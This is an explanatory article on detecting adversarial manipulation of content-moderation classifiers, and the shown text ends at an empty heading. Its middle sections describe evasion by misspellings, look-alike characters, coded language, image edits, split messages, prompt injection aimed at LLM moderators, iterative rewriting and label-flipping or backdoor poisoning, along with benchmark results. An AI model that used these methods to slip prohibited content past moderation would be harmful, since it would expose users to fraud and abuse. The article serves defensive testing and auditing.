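# Detecting adversarial manipulation of content-moderation classifiers

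## What a moderation classifier decides and how it errs

Content moderation means deciding which posts, images, videos and messages an online service will carry. Each service writes a policy on matters such as threats, nudity, fraud and self-harm, and applies it to everything its users submit. On the largest platforms, software now does most of the moderation. A moderation classifier is a model that scores content for violations of the policy. The service compares the score with a threshold chosen in advance to decide whether to publish the item, remove it or hold it for human review.

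Moderation classifiers approve some prohibited material and reject some that is allowed. Spammers and sellers of banned goods profit from the first kind of mistake, and can try to cause it by altering their material, probing the classifier for weak spots or corrupting the examples it learns from. Detecting this manipulation requires first knowing what mistakes the classifier makes without it.

### One post, from submission to appeal

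Meta checks Facebook posts when they are submitted and says that most either clearly break the rules or clearly comply. Its *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes two separate systems. A model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech or graphic violence, and an enforcement system uses that prediction to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. An auditor has to distinguish between the two because a change in the enforcement threshold can mean that the same score leads to removal one month and approval the next, even if the model hasn't changed.

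A service with human reviewers in effect uses two cut-offs. According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), the company may remove a post when its systems are "near-certain" that it breaks a rule, and queues it for review when they are less confident. A post below the lower cut-off is published. Meta ranks the queue by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule, so an unclear post on a mild subject with a small audience may wait a long time. The reviewers' decisions then become training data for the next version of the classifier.

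Viewers can still report a post after it has been approved. A person may not review the report, since Meta, for one, handles some reports with technology alone. Users can also appeal when a platform removes their post. TikTok, for example, tells users when it has removed their content, explains why and gives them a way to contest the decision. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, makes such challenges a legal right. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions about users' content or accounts in two years.

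An appeal can restore a permitted post that the classifier removed, and a report can bring down a prohibited post that it approved. Appeals come from the poster, who knows the post was removed and minds, while reports have to come from a viewer who objects to the post.

### Text models, image models and models that read the policy

The older kind of text classifier learns the policy from examples. People label thousands of posts under written instructions, and engineers adjust the model until its scores reproduce the labels. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes one that OpenAI built this way, with a separate prediction for each of eight categories, including harassment and hateful threats. Many platforms have started with BERT, a comparatively small language model, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on labelled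 abuse. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Google researchers, found such models good at detecting explicit slurs but weak on sarcasm, coded language and anything that depends on context. They are also slow to change, because a new rule requires new labels. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reported that going from a few hundred expert labels to a few thousand usually takes several months at Meta.

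Some image models look for nudity or other visible content. Others compare a new picture with pictures that reviewers have already judged, which works very well for exact copies. Near-copies are harder, as Meta illustrates with three images. The first is a piece of health misinformation, and the second is a screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar along the top. The third looks almost identical, but two changed words make its headline true. A person can tell the difference at a glance, but a matching system removes the accurate version if it is too loose and lets the screenshot through if it is too strict.

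A service can instead use a large language model, the kind of general text-generating model behind chatbots. It puts both the policy and the content into the prompt, the text that the model receives as input. Liu and colleagues form the prompt by joining an instruction, a policy and a piece of content end to end, then take the model's probability p that the content violates the policy. The service counts the item as a violation when p ≥ τ, and it chooses the threshold τ using a set of labelled examples to reach the error rates it wants. To change the policy, it edits the prompt.

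That convenience has drawbacks. According to *Case as Judge* (2026), even minor changes in a policy's wording or layout can alter the decision on unchanged content. When the model writes out its reasoning before the label, the reasoning usually contains the verdict already, so p is close to 0 or 1, leaving few intermediate scores for a threshold to separate. Liu and colleagues reduce this problem by sampling several lines of reasoning and averaging the results. A model's errors also depend on its training. In one study that Kath and colleagues review, models tuned only to follow instructions labelled too little content as abusive, while models tuned further on human preferences labelled too much.

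Running a large model on every post would cost too much. Platforms instead give easy cases to small, fast models and keep the large ones for ambiguous content, according to Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection*. A single post may therefore pass through several classifiers, and "the classifier" below means whatever combination produces the decision.

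AI services use the same kind of filter on their own traffic. Llama Guard, a family of models that Meta released for this purpose, checks both a user's prompt to a chatbot and the chatbot's answer. An administrator can give it a new policy without retraining it, and a later version also handles images. Here a message to a chatbot takes the place of a post, and usually only the sender reads the reply.

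### How far automation has gone

TikTok automates most of its video removals. According to company figures reported by IT-Online, it removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, 152.6 million of them (87 percent) by automated means. In the first quarter of 2026 it removed 184.0 million, 178.0 million of them (97 percent) by automated means. TikTok later reinstated 8.8 million videos in that quarter. These figures cover only removals, about 0.5 percent of uploads, and do not show how many of the videos that stayed up had been reviewed by a person.

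Meta now uses language models for some of the work of human reviewers. In 2025 it was already using them to take posts out of the review queue when it was sure they broke no rule, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. In March 2026 it announced that it would rely less on outside moderation firms and more on tools built on language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Later that year, the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced about half of all human review requests and that Meta wanted them to handle 90% for certain types of content by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026).

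Half of the review requests is far fewer than half of all decisions, because machines had long handled the clear cases. But the requests that used to go to people were the unclear and consequential ones, where human judgment mattered most. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) keeps some tasks for people, including writing the policies, evaluating the models and making the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

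Employees have objected to the pace. Some told the Guardian in November 2026 that "skeleton teams" remained, a few with half their former staff, and that the new systems misread nuance and wrongly took down posts, especially in languages other than English. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports these accounts and Meta's reply that in its tests the models err less often than people. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, were more hopeful but still asked for regular audits of actual performance. They think AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*).

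### Counting the mistakes

A hypothetical platform receives 1,000,000 posts a day, of which 10,000 break its policy. This example leaves out human review to keep the arithmetic simple, so the classifier either approves or removes every post.

| | Removed | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited posts | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Permitted posts | 1,980 | 988,020 | 990,000 |
| Total | 10,980 | 989,020 | 1,000,000 |

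The 1,000 prohibited posts that the classifier approved are its misses, or false negatives. The 1,980 permitted posts that it removed are wrongful removals, or false positives. Five rates follow from the table:

- Prevalence is the share of all submitted posts that are prohibited: 10,000 / 1,000,000, or 1 percent.
- Recall is the share of prohibited posts that the classifier catches: 9,000 / 10,000, or 90 percent. The miss rate is the remainder, 10 percent.
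- Precision is the share of removed posts that were in fact prohibited: 9,000 / 10,980, or 82.0 percent.
- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right: (9,000 + 988,020) / 1,000,000, or 99.7 percent.
- The share of approved posts that are prohibited is 1,000 / 989,020, or about 0.10 percent.

Accuracy is close to useless for judging a moderation classifier because violations are rare. If 1 percent of items broke the rules, a platform that approved everything would be right 99.0 percent of the time. The problem gets worse as violations get rarer. In a sample of prompts from OpenAI's users, Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04 percent and hateful threats in 0.017 percent, so a filter that never flagged self-harm would be 99.96 percent accurate. They had the same problem when they audited their human labellers, whose agreement with the auditors could look arbitrarily high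 because nearly every item was harmless. They switched to samples rich in flagged items and judged precision and recall together.

Precision can also mislead, because it depends on prevalence. The example classifier wrongly removes only 0.2 percent of permitted posts, yet 18 percent of its removals are wrong because there are 99 permitted posts for every prohibited one. If prevalence fell to 0.1 percent and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, it would catch 900 prohibited posts and wrongly remove 1,998 permitted ones, so its precision would drop from 82 percent to 31 percent.

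Raising the classifier's threshold flags fewer permitted posts but lets more prohibited ones through, and lowering it does the reverse. The best setting depends on how harmful the service considers each kind of mistake, so a filter for threats against children should have a different threshold from one for mild profanity.

These rates count each post once, however many people saw it, and prevalence in this example means the share of submitted items that violate policy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest counts views instead, and defines prevalence as the views of violating content divided by all views on that day. By this measure, a missed post adds nothing if nobody opens it and can outweigh a thousand others if it goes viral. Both definitions are legitimate,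 but a figure based on one can't be used to check a figure based on the other.

### Error, drift and manipulation

The 1,000 misses can have different origins. Some are ordinary errors caused by faulty learning or software bugs. Markov and colleagues found that their classifier could flag a harmless phrase that named immigrants, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing the phrase were hateful. That was a wrongful removal, but the same kind of faulty learning also produces misses. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug caused the number of false positives to more than double for a brief period in late 2025.

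Drift is a change over time in the content, the policy or the labels that shifts error rates without any attack. For example, slang changes, a new scam appears, or the service rewrites a rule. Changes in labeling can also shift measurements when the content stays the same. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to better training and new workflows for the reviewers who label the samples. An outside supplier can cause a similar shift. Help Net Security notes that toxicity scores from the same commercial service have varied markedly between test periods.

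Manipulation is a deliberate action by an interested party to make the classifier approve content that the policy prohibits. Evasion changes the submitted content but not the classifier, while poisoning corrupts the labels, reports or examples that the service uses to train or tune the classifier. Manipulation differs from error and drift because it is intentional, but a database of decisions doesn't record intent. If the classifier misses one post because it uses new slang and another because its author reworded it to avoid detection, the database shows both as approved items with low scores.

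Manipulation is harder to notice than other problems because a poster whose prohibited item is approved has no reason to complain. By contrast, someone whose permitted post is wrongly removed gets a notice and may appeal, which alerts the service to its mistake. Viewers can report prohibited posts, but they do so unreliably. Dobi and colleagues point out that some users do not report content they were looking for, and across Pinterest's policies they found only a weak correlation between measured prevalence and confirmed user reports. In a private group where every member wants the material, or in a conversation with a chatbot, there may be no one to object. Unless the service samples approved posts at random, a miss that nobody reports also tends not to reach a reviewer, and so does not become a training example for the next classifier.

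The usual dashboards do not help much in detecting manipulation either. Suppose manipulation doubled the misses on the example platform from 1,000 to 2,000 a day and changed nothing else. Recall would fall from 90 to 80 percent, a serious drop, but the platform can compute recall only if it knows how many prohibited posts it approved. Accuracy would fall only from 99.7 to 99.6 percent, and precision from 82.0 to 80.2 percent. Appeals would stay the same, and removals would fall by about 9 percent, which a manager could easily mistake for better behaviour by users.

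## How classifiers are led to approve prohibited material

People who want a prohibited post approved usually know very little about the classifier. A spammer sees one message go through and another disappear, and has to guess why. Security researchers describe these limits in a threat model, a statement of what an attacker knows, what they can change and how many attempts they get.

### What the manipulator knows

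In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit items and see the result. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Some black-box attackers see only the classifier's decisions. Others see its scores, which are more useful because they show whether a failed attempt came close.

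Most users of a platform see only its moderation decisions. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2019), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, assumed a user who has weak hints from what gets flagged, plus public collections of comments that people have labelled as toxic. That can be enough to get prohibited material approved, because an alteration that fools one model often fools another, so a manipulator can practise on a substitute without submitting anything to the real classifier.

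Some manipulators know more about a classifier than an ordinary user does, and operators should plan for them. A company that sells moderation as an online service may return a score with each decision, and some moderation models are public. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) mentions one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download. If a platform uses a public model unchanged, a manipulator who guesses which one it is can study a complete copy in private.

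The number of attempts an attacker can make also matters. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A paying customer of an automated service can send that many far more easily than someone who risks an account with every post. Platforms limit how often an account or internet address can post, but *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), which describes Google's experience, notes that these limits have contributed to a black market in accounts and addresses.

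### Content that people must still understand

A threat that nobody recognises as a threat is no use to its author. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, put this constraint into a formula. Let d be the amount of alteration, U(d) the share of intended readers who still understand the message, and D(d) the probability that the classifier flags it. The manipulator does best at the d that maximises

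U(d) × (1 − D(d)).

Suppose every reader understands the unaltered message, but the classifier flags it 90 percent of the time. The share of readers who understand the message, multiplied by its chance of approval, is 1 × 0.1, or 0.10. If moderate alteration leaves 80 percent of readers able to follow the message and lowers the flag rate to 45 percent, the product rises to 0.8 × 0.55, or 0.44. If heavy alteration leaves only 20 percent able to follow it and lowers the flag rate to 10 percent, the product falls to 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18.

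Fillies and colleagues model readers' understanding as an S-shaped curve, U(d) ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β))), where d is the amount of alteration, β is the amount at which half the readers lose the meaning, and α sets how steeply understanding falls. Shared slang and experience raise β. A closed group can therefore alter its messages more than a seller looking for strangers can and still be understood, and its members are also unlikely to report anything.

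Their experiment supports the model's claim about detection better than its claim about comprehension. They altered 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation in seven ways and at five strengths, then gave them to seven language models. Detection fell significantly with more alteration in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and method, and comprehension in 33. But the "readers" were also language models, which had to reconstruct the original words. Kurita and colleagues instead asked ten people to rate 200 comments, some original and some altered, and the ratings showed no statistically significant loss of toxicity. The test was small and half the comments were harmless to begin with, so it could easily have missed a modest loss.

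### Text that reads differently to the model

A classifier processes text as character codes, while a reader sees shapes on a screen. Different codes can produce nearly identical shapes, and formatting can hide a passage from the reader but not from the classifier. Bursztein describes a spammer who put the names of reputable websites in a part of an email that Gmail did not display. The recipient saw only the advertisement, but the filter also processed the hidden names.

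Visible misspellings can also get prohibited material past a classifier. People can still read a misspelt word, but an older classifier may process it as a word it does not recognize. Adding harmless text around an insult can also weaken the signal that the classifier uses to detect it.

NIST traces work on fooling spam filters to 2004. In 2019, Kurita and colleagues attacked a BERT-based classifier by combining misspellings and look-alike characters with harmless padding. Its recall fell from 91 to 60 percent on toxic Wikipedia comments and from 72 to 34 percent on offensive tweets. Training on altered examples recovered part of the loss.

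*Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2023) reported attack success rates of over 98 percent against a classifier that assigned several toxicity labels at once. This Amazon study counted only posts that the classifier had caught before alteration, and its attack search used the classifier's scores, which platforms rarely show to posters. Some of the altered tweets printed in the paper are no longer insulting, so not every counted success would be a miss under a written policy. Here too, training on altered examples made the classifiers more robust.

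Both studies tested small models of the BERT generation, so their percentages are weak evidence about current language models. In the 2026 experiment by Fillies and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini still flagged over 80 percent of statements at the strongest level of one kind of spelling change. The weakness of small models still matters on platforms that use a small, fast model to approve the easy cases, since a disguised post may never reach a larger model.

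Manipulation of this kind leaves evidence in the file. The stored text differs from what the screen displays, a single word mixes alphabets, or a long passage is unrelated to the rest. Restoring the ordinary spelling may also raise the classifier's score sharply. Typing errors and decorative lettering can produce some of the same signs, so none of them proves intent.

### Coded and indirect language

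Coded language can use correctly spelt words. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) sorts it into 11 mechanisms according to how writers hide a meaning and how readers recover it. Some change the form of a word, for example by abbreviating it or replacing it with something that sounds similar. Others keep the form but change what it means, as when a community gives an ordinary word a second sense, refers to a person by a nickname or describes a thing without naming it. Writers also use metaphors, emoji and other languages, and may combine several mechanisms in one expression.

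Coded language can get past a classifier that was trained before the code existed. Once moderators recognise a code word, users can replace it, and a list of known terms goes out of date. Firoozfar and colleagues tested this on 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts, chosen to include plenty of coded language. Two conventional classifiers were about 68 percent accurate on posts built around terms absent from their training data. GPT-5.4 reached 78.5 percent without a list of coding mechanisms, and 84.3 percent when its prompt explained all 11. The same explanation raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy by only one point, and some narrower taxonomies made the models perform worse than they did with no taxonomy.

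Locating the coded expressions was harder. GPT-5.4 found 48 percent of the expressions that human annotators had marked, and 62 percent with the full explanation. These results cover all kinds of coded language, including polite euphemisms and in-group jokes. A coded post is not necessarily prohibited, and a service that removed all coded posts would wrongly remove many.

Code words can also make it harder to keep a message readable. In the experiment by Fillies and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini failed to detect 80 percent of statements at the fourth of the five strengths. The same model could reconstruct a single unfamiliar code word in only 40 percent of cases. People who already know the code would presumably do much better, so this approach is more attractive to an established group than to a spammer addressing the public.

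A single post often gives only weak evidence that a word has a coded meaning. The word may make no literal sense in context, or someone may reply as if it meant something else. The evidence is stronger across many posts, because the same odd usage appears in similar contexts and spreads from one account to others.

### Altered images and divided messages

Small changes to an image's pixels can reverse a classifier's decision while the picture looks the same to a person. NIST suggests this may happen because the models rely partly on features that do not match human perception. Because pixel values, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts, an attacker who has the model can calculate which small changes will lower the score. In video, the changes may affect every frame or only a few.

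Actual offenders often use cruder methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate trusted websites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 evasion attempts that used simple edits such as cropping and blurring. Such edits can also get a known picture past an image-matching system, as Meta's screenshot example showed.

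A picture with a simple edit tends to still closely match a known picture, but a change calculated to fool the classifier is harder to detect. One possible sign is an unstable decision, which a little added noise reverses, though an attacker who expects this check can prepare for it. NIST cites work that defeated ten methods of detecting altered inputs and concludes that detecting them is about as hard as making the classifier resist them.

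Other manipulators split a message into parts rather than altering it. A harmless photograph and a harmless caption can together make a threat, and a prohibited offer can run across several posts. A filter that checks each message in a chatbot conversation separately has the same weakness, since a user can begin with innocent-looking requests and move gradually towards a prohibited one. A model that processes text and images together can capture more of the meaning, but it is not settled whether such a model is harder to fool. NIST cites papers that found some added resilience and others that reported successful attacks on both kinds of input at once.

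When a message is split into parts, each part gets a low score, but the whole gets a higher one. The parts may come from one account within a short time, or may look oddly incomplete on their own. A defender can use this evidence only if the service keeps the parts linked. If a log stores separate scores for a picture and its caption without linking them, the evidence is lost.

A model can also overlook some of the violations in an item that contains several. Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, tested more than 20 language models on such content. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.79 when they counted all labels together, but 0.54 when they gave rare violations the same weight as common ones. They did not test deliberate concealment, but a user who posts a rare and serious violation beside a common insult might be penalized only for the insult.

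### Text that addresses the moderator

Older classifiers turn a post into scores and cannot follow instructions. A language model can, and it receives the policy and the post in the same prompt. NIST writes that generative models "combine the data and instruction channels". The model may therefore treat text in a post as an instruction about how to judge that post. This is prompt injection, and it is indirect when the instruction is in material that the model was only supposed to examine.

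Developers try to prevent this by ranking instructions. When instructions conflict, the model should obey its developer first, then the business that uses it, then the end user. Neumann and colleagues point out that a platform's moderation policy is then one of several instructions, not all of which the platform controls. They argue that such instructions are too unreliable to guarantee how a model will behave.

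Experiments on ordinary content give some support to that view. Dong and colleagues found that models often followed their general safety training even when a platform's rules permitted what the training discouraged. This shows that a written policy does not reliably control the model's decisions, though the same tendency might help it resist an instruction planted in a post. *Case as Judge* cites evidence that a model's judgment also shifts with the length of the input and the position of the relevant information, so a long submission could affect the decision without containing any instruction.

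Prompt injection can leave unusually direct evidence. The injected passage is addressed to an evaluator instead of the post's readers and may mention the rules or the desired verdict. Removing it may change the classifier's decision. The author may also hide the passage in formatting or blank space. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) deals with a similar problem, in which applicants write the documents that an AI system assesses. Its design converts each submission to a standard form, then scores signs of attempted injection separately from the merits of the application. A moderation service could do the same, as long as it allowed for posts that only discuss prompt injection or complain about moderators.

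### Refusals as feedback

Manipulators can also learn from refusals. They can change a rejected post, resubmit it to see whether the change helped, and repeat this until a version is approved. *EvoHarmBench* (2026) found that repeated rewriting raised attack success substantially across 13 moderation systems. Bursztein describes underground services that let criminals test malicious files against antivirus software before using them.

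He recommends giving attackers as little feedback as possible and delaying it. On a platform, this conflicts with the interests of honest users, who need a prompt explanation to appeal. A service can still withhold the numerical score, since users can appeal without it, but it can't hide the removal of a post from the person who posted it.

Repeated attempts leave a series of similar submissions, several removed and then one approved. The removed posts may be more informative than the approved one, which can look harmless by itself. A careful manipulator spreads the attempts over many accounts, and one who practises on a substitute model leaves no failed attempts in the platform's records.

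### Corrupted training labels

Poisoning corrupts the data used to train the next version of the classifier. User reports and reviewers' decisions can become training labels, so someone who supplies enough false ones can teach the model to approve prohibited material. Bursztein describes how spammers reported huge numbers of spam emails in Gmail as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts like this between late November 2017 and early 2018.

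NIST uses the term "label flipping" for attacks that use false labels. An attacker who can't influence the labels may still submit examples that distort what the model learns, even when they are labeled correctly. In a backdoor attack, the model learns to associate a particular pattern with permitted content, and later approves prohibited items that contain it. An attacker can also try to disrupt the classifier more generally. Researchers showed in 2008 that poisoned training data could make a spam filter reject so much legitimate email that its owner would have to stop using it.

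General disruption shows up in the usual measures of performance, but a narrow attack may not. Suppose 50 of the example platform's 10,000 prohibited posts a day advertise one kind of fraud, and the classifier caught 45 of them before the attack. If poisoning makes it miss all 50, its overall recall falls only from 90 to 89.55 percent. An auditor who measured recall separately for that kind of fraud would see it drop from 90 percent to zero.

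Evidence of manipulated training labels lies in the training data and in the differences between model versions. A small group of accounts may supply an unusually large share of the labels, or users' labels may conflict with those from trusted reviewers. After retraining, the new model may approve a narrow class of posts that the previous version removed, although neither the posts nor the policy has changed.

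## Testing a classifier against deliberate evasion

An operator can look for a classifier's weak spots before manipulators find them. In a robustness test, the tester takes prohibited items that the classifier catches, alters them as a manipulator might, and submits them again. The main result is the attack success rate, the share of altered items that the classifier approves.

### Building the test

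The tester should start with items that the classifier catches in unaltered form, because an item it misses anyway can't show whether the alteration worked. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) repeats an earlier test of three hate-speech detectors and draws its items at random from those that all three flagged. This means each detector is tested on the same items, though items that all three catch are probably easier to detect than average.

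The items must also break the written policy, which testers sometimes assume without checking. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined tests that try to make chatbots comply with forbidden requests, which also measure attack success rates. One published test included ten "harmful" requests about political activities. By their reading of OpenAI's policy, complying would clearly break the rules for only one of the ten, while seven were borderline and two were harmless.

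After a tester alters the items, people have to judge each one again under the same policy. Suppose a tester alters 200 posts that the classifier caught, and reviewers find that 160 still break the policy and 40 no longer do. The classifier approves 64 of the 160 and 36 of the 40. The attack success rate is 64 / 160, or 40 percent. A tester who skipped the human check would report 100 / 200, or 50 percent, and would count 36 correct approvals as errors. Some testers count only the 64 but divide by all 200, which gives 32 percent. That figure measures how often an evasion attempt works, with attempts that remove the violation counted as failures.

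With only 160 posts, chance can also shift the result noticeably. A 95 percent confidence interval around the 40 percent runs from about 32 to 48 percent, so a new version of the classifier that scored 36 percent would not clearly be better.

The number of tries can matter far more than the sample size. If one try has probability p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

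1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each independent attempt has a 5 percent chance of evading the classifier, twelve attempts have a 46 percent chance of producing at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison of two attack methods, one with a reported success rate of 31 percent using a single response per request, the other with 89 percent using 392. With 392 responses, even a 1 percent chance each time would produce at least one success 98 percent of the time, so the comparison could not show which method was better.

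A tester should state the threat model and the number of tries with every score. Resubmitting the unaltered items the same number of times also helps, because the classifier may sometimes change its answer on identical content.

### Testing one feature at a time

A functional test isolates one feature of language. For example, it might contain only threats, or only hateful sentences with one kind of altered spelling. The tester adds harmless sentences that look similar, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it. *HateCheck* (2021) introduced 29 functional tests for English, and *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the approach to ten languages.

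Writing good test sentences takes many native speakers. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) presents tests for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, built from 655 sentence templates per language. Three native speakers checked each of 16,415 sentences. The researchers kept the 13,579 for which all three agreed with the intended label and nobody objected to the phrasing.

The language models tested did well on direct threats and slurs. They did worst on replies that quote or mention hateful language to condemn it, often labelling these replies hateful. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) found the same weakness in three models on the English tests. Llama-3 mislabelled 94 percent of the replies that quoted hate speech, Flan-T5 85 percent and Mistral 77 percent.

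Those results also affect how to interpret the tests of altered spelling. In one, Llama-3 missed only 8 percent of hateful sentences, while Flan-T5 missed 25 percent and Mistral 33 percent. Llama-3 looks the most robust of the three, but it was also the most likely to flag harmless replies, and a model that flags almost anything containing a hateful word will catch many altered versions. A robustness score should therefore be reported with the model's score on permitted content.

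Functional tests can also reveal when an update has made a classifier worse. Ng and colleagues trained nine open models further on labelled social media posts, then tested them again. Many scores rose, but seven of the nine models got worse on Mandarin, with Gemma's F1 score falling from 0.77 to 0.65. The researchers suggest this happened because the Mandarin tests include altered spellings that were rare in the training posts. That can't be the whole explanation, since seven of the nine models improved on the tests for Singlish, Singapore's variety of English, which include altered spellings too.

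Each functional test varies one feature, so engineers can use a bad score to identify what to work on. But the test sentences are short and deliberately unambiguous, and every feature gets its own test, however common or rare it is on the platform. Functional tests also don't include a user who reads the refusal and tries something else.

### Past evasions and adaptive tests

Testing on a fixed set of past evasions is closer to what users do. *EvoHarmBench*, published in August 2026 by researchers mostly at Alibaba, starts with 5,002 Chinese-language posts that got past moderation on shopping, social media and local-service platforms and were later reported by users. The posts cover pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, and advertising that draws customers to other sites. Five professional moderators recorded what each post meant and how its author had disguised it.

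An operator can run the same fixed test set against every new version of a classifier and compare the results directly. But the set contains only disguises someone has already noticed, so it will lack any kind of evasion that viewers never reported. A classifier can get better at catching familiar disguises without getting better at catching new ones.

An adaptive test continues after the classifier rejects a post. *EvoHarmBench* sorted harmful posts into 229 clusters with similar meanings and disguises. For each cluster, a language model drafted a general approach to rewriting and applied it to every post. The classifier under test then judged the rewrites, and the language model scored how much of the harmful meaning had survived. Over twelve rounds, the model used both results to revise its approach, keeping a revision only if the cluster's score improved.

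For rewrite i, let bᵢ be 1 if the classifier approved it and 0 if not, and let cᵢ be the meaning score, from 0 to 1. The attack success rate over n posts is

(1/n) × Σ 1[bᵢ = 1 and cᵢ ≥ 0.5],

where the bracketed term counts 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. An unreadable rewrite therefore earns nothing, even if the classifier approves it.

The researchers tested thirteen models, seven of them leading language models. They also submitted all 5,002 posts as collected, with the same moderation prompts, to separate the effect of the rewriting from the difficulty of the posts.

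| Model | Missed as collected | Attack success after twelve rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

A test that measured only the results in the first column would have missed more than half the problem. Most of the increase came in the early rounds, so an attacker would not have needed all twelve.

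The 80.3 percent success rate includes posts that the models missed before any rewriting. On average, the models initially caught 61.6 percent of the posts, and the success rate rose by 42.0 points. Rewriting therefore defeated about 68 percent of the initial catches if every post missed at the start still counted as a success at the end, and a higher share if some did not.

Results also vary widely between kinds of content, which can't be seen from the average. The seven models did best on abuse, where 62.5 percent of attacks succeeded, and worst on pornography, where 91.7 percent did. For GPT-5.5, the rate ranged from 46.8 percent on abuse to 97.7 percent on gambling and fraud, so a payments company could learn little about its own risk from the model's overall score.

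Three smaller open models did even worse. The researchers tested each in its original form and after further training on 5,000 labelled posts from a working moderation platform. The attack success rate fell from 92.2 to 89.1 percent for one model, but rose from 91.2 to 91.4 percent for another and from 90.6 to 92.5 percent for the third. The training posts were a balanced mix of harmful and harmless content, not rewrites produced by the test itself, so training on those rewrites might still help. Kurita and colleagues had some success training on altered examples, though against an attack that did not adapt.

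### How much of the 80 percent is real

The result depends heavily on the meaning score, because a language model decided whether most rewrites were still harmful. *EvoHarmBench* reports a human check of 438 rewrites that a classifier had approved. The score had marked 272 of them as still harmful, and people agreed on 228, or 83.8 percent. People also found harm in 128 of the 166 that the score had not marked as harmful. Overall, the score matched people's judgments 60.7 percent of the time, while calling every rewrite harmful would have matched them 81.3 percent of the time.

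The average success rate of 80.3 percent may be too high, although the researchers treat their rates as a conservative lower bound because the score overlooked so many harmful rewrites. They deliberately chose half of the original sample from low-scoring rewrites, which make up at most a fifth of the leading models' results, so the sample overrepresents them. If only 83.8 percent of the counted successes were real, the average falls to about 67 percent. Adding back the overlooked rewrites could raise it to about 82 percent, but only if the classifiers had approved every rewrite that the test did not count. The true figure could be anywhere between the two, still far above the 38.4 percent for the posts as collected.

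Errors in judging success can also distort comparisons between classifiers. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50 percent, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. It still reports 60 percent for one and 46 percent for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on their outputs. They recommend checking the judge separately for each system and each method of attack.

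The choice of attacker affects the result even more. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the classifier, the rewriting model in the main *EvoHarmBench* test scored 73.0 percent. A second model scored 39.9 percent, and a third only 12.3 percent, largely because it responded to most requests to rewrite harmful posts by refusing or by making the posts harmless. An operator who tested with only the third model might conclude that the classifier was safe. A low score is good evidence of safety only if the tester can show that the attack was serious.

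Unlike most users of a platform, the attacker received the classifier's explanation of each decision as well as the decision itself. The researchers also tested the attack without feedback, by giving 1,000 finished rewrites to models that had not been used to produce them. Success rates fell from 72–77 percent to 49–55 percent. Withholding feedback would therefore help, but a manipulator who practised on another model could still get about half of the posts through.

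The test covers only Chinese text. It contains no permitted posts, so a classifier that blocked everything would get a perfect score. The advertising prompt told the models to approve a post when the evidence was insufficient, which may have raised the miss rates for advertising posts both before and after rewriting.

### Commercial image services

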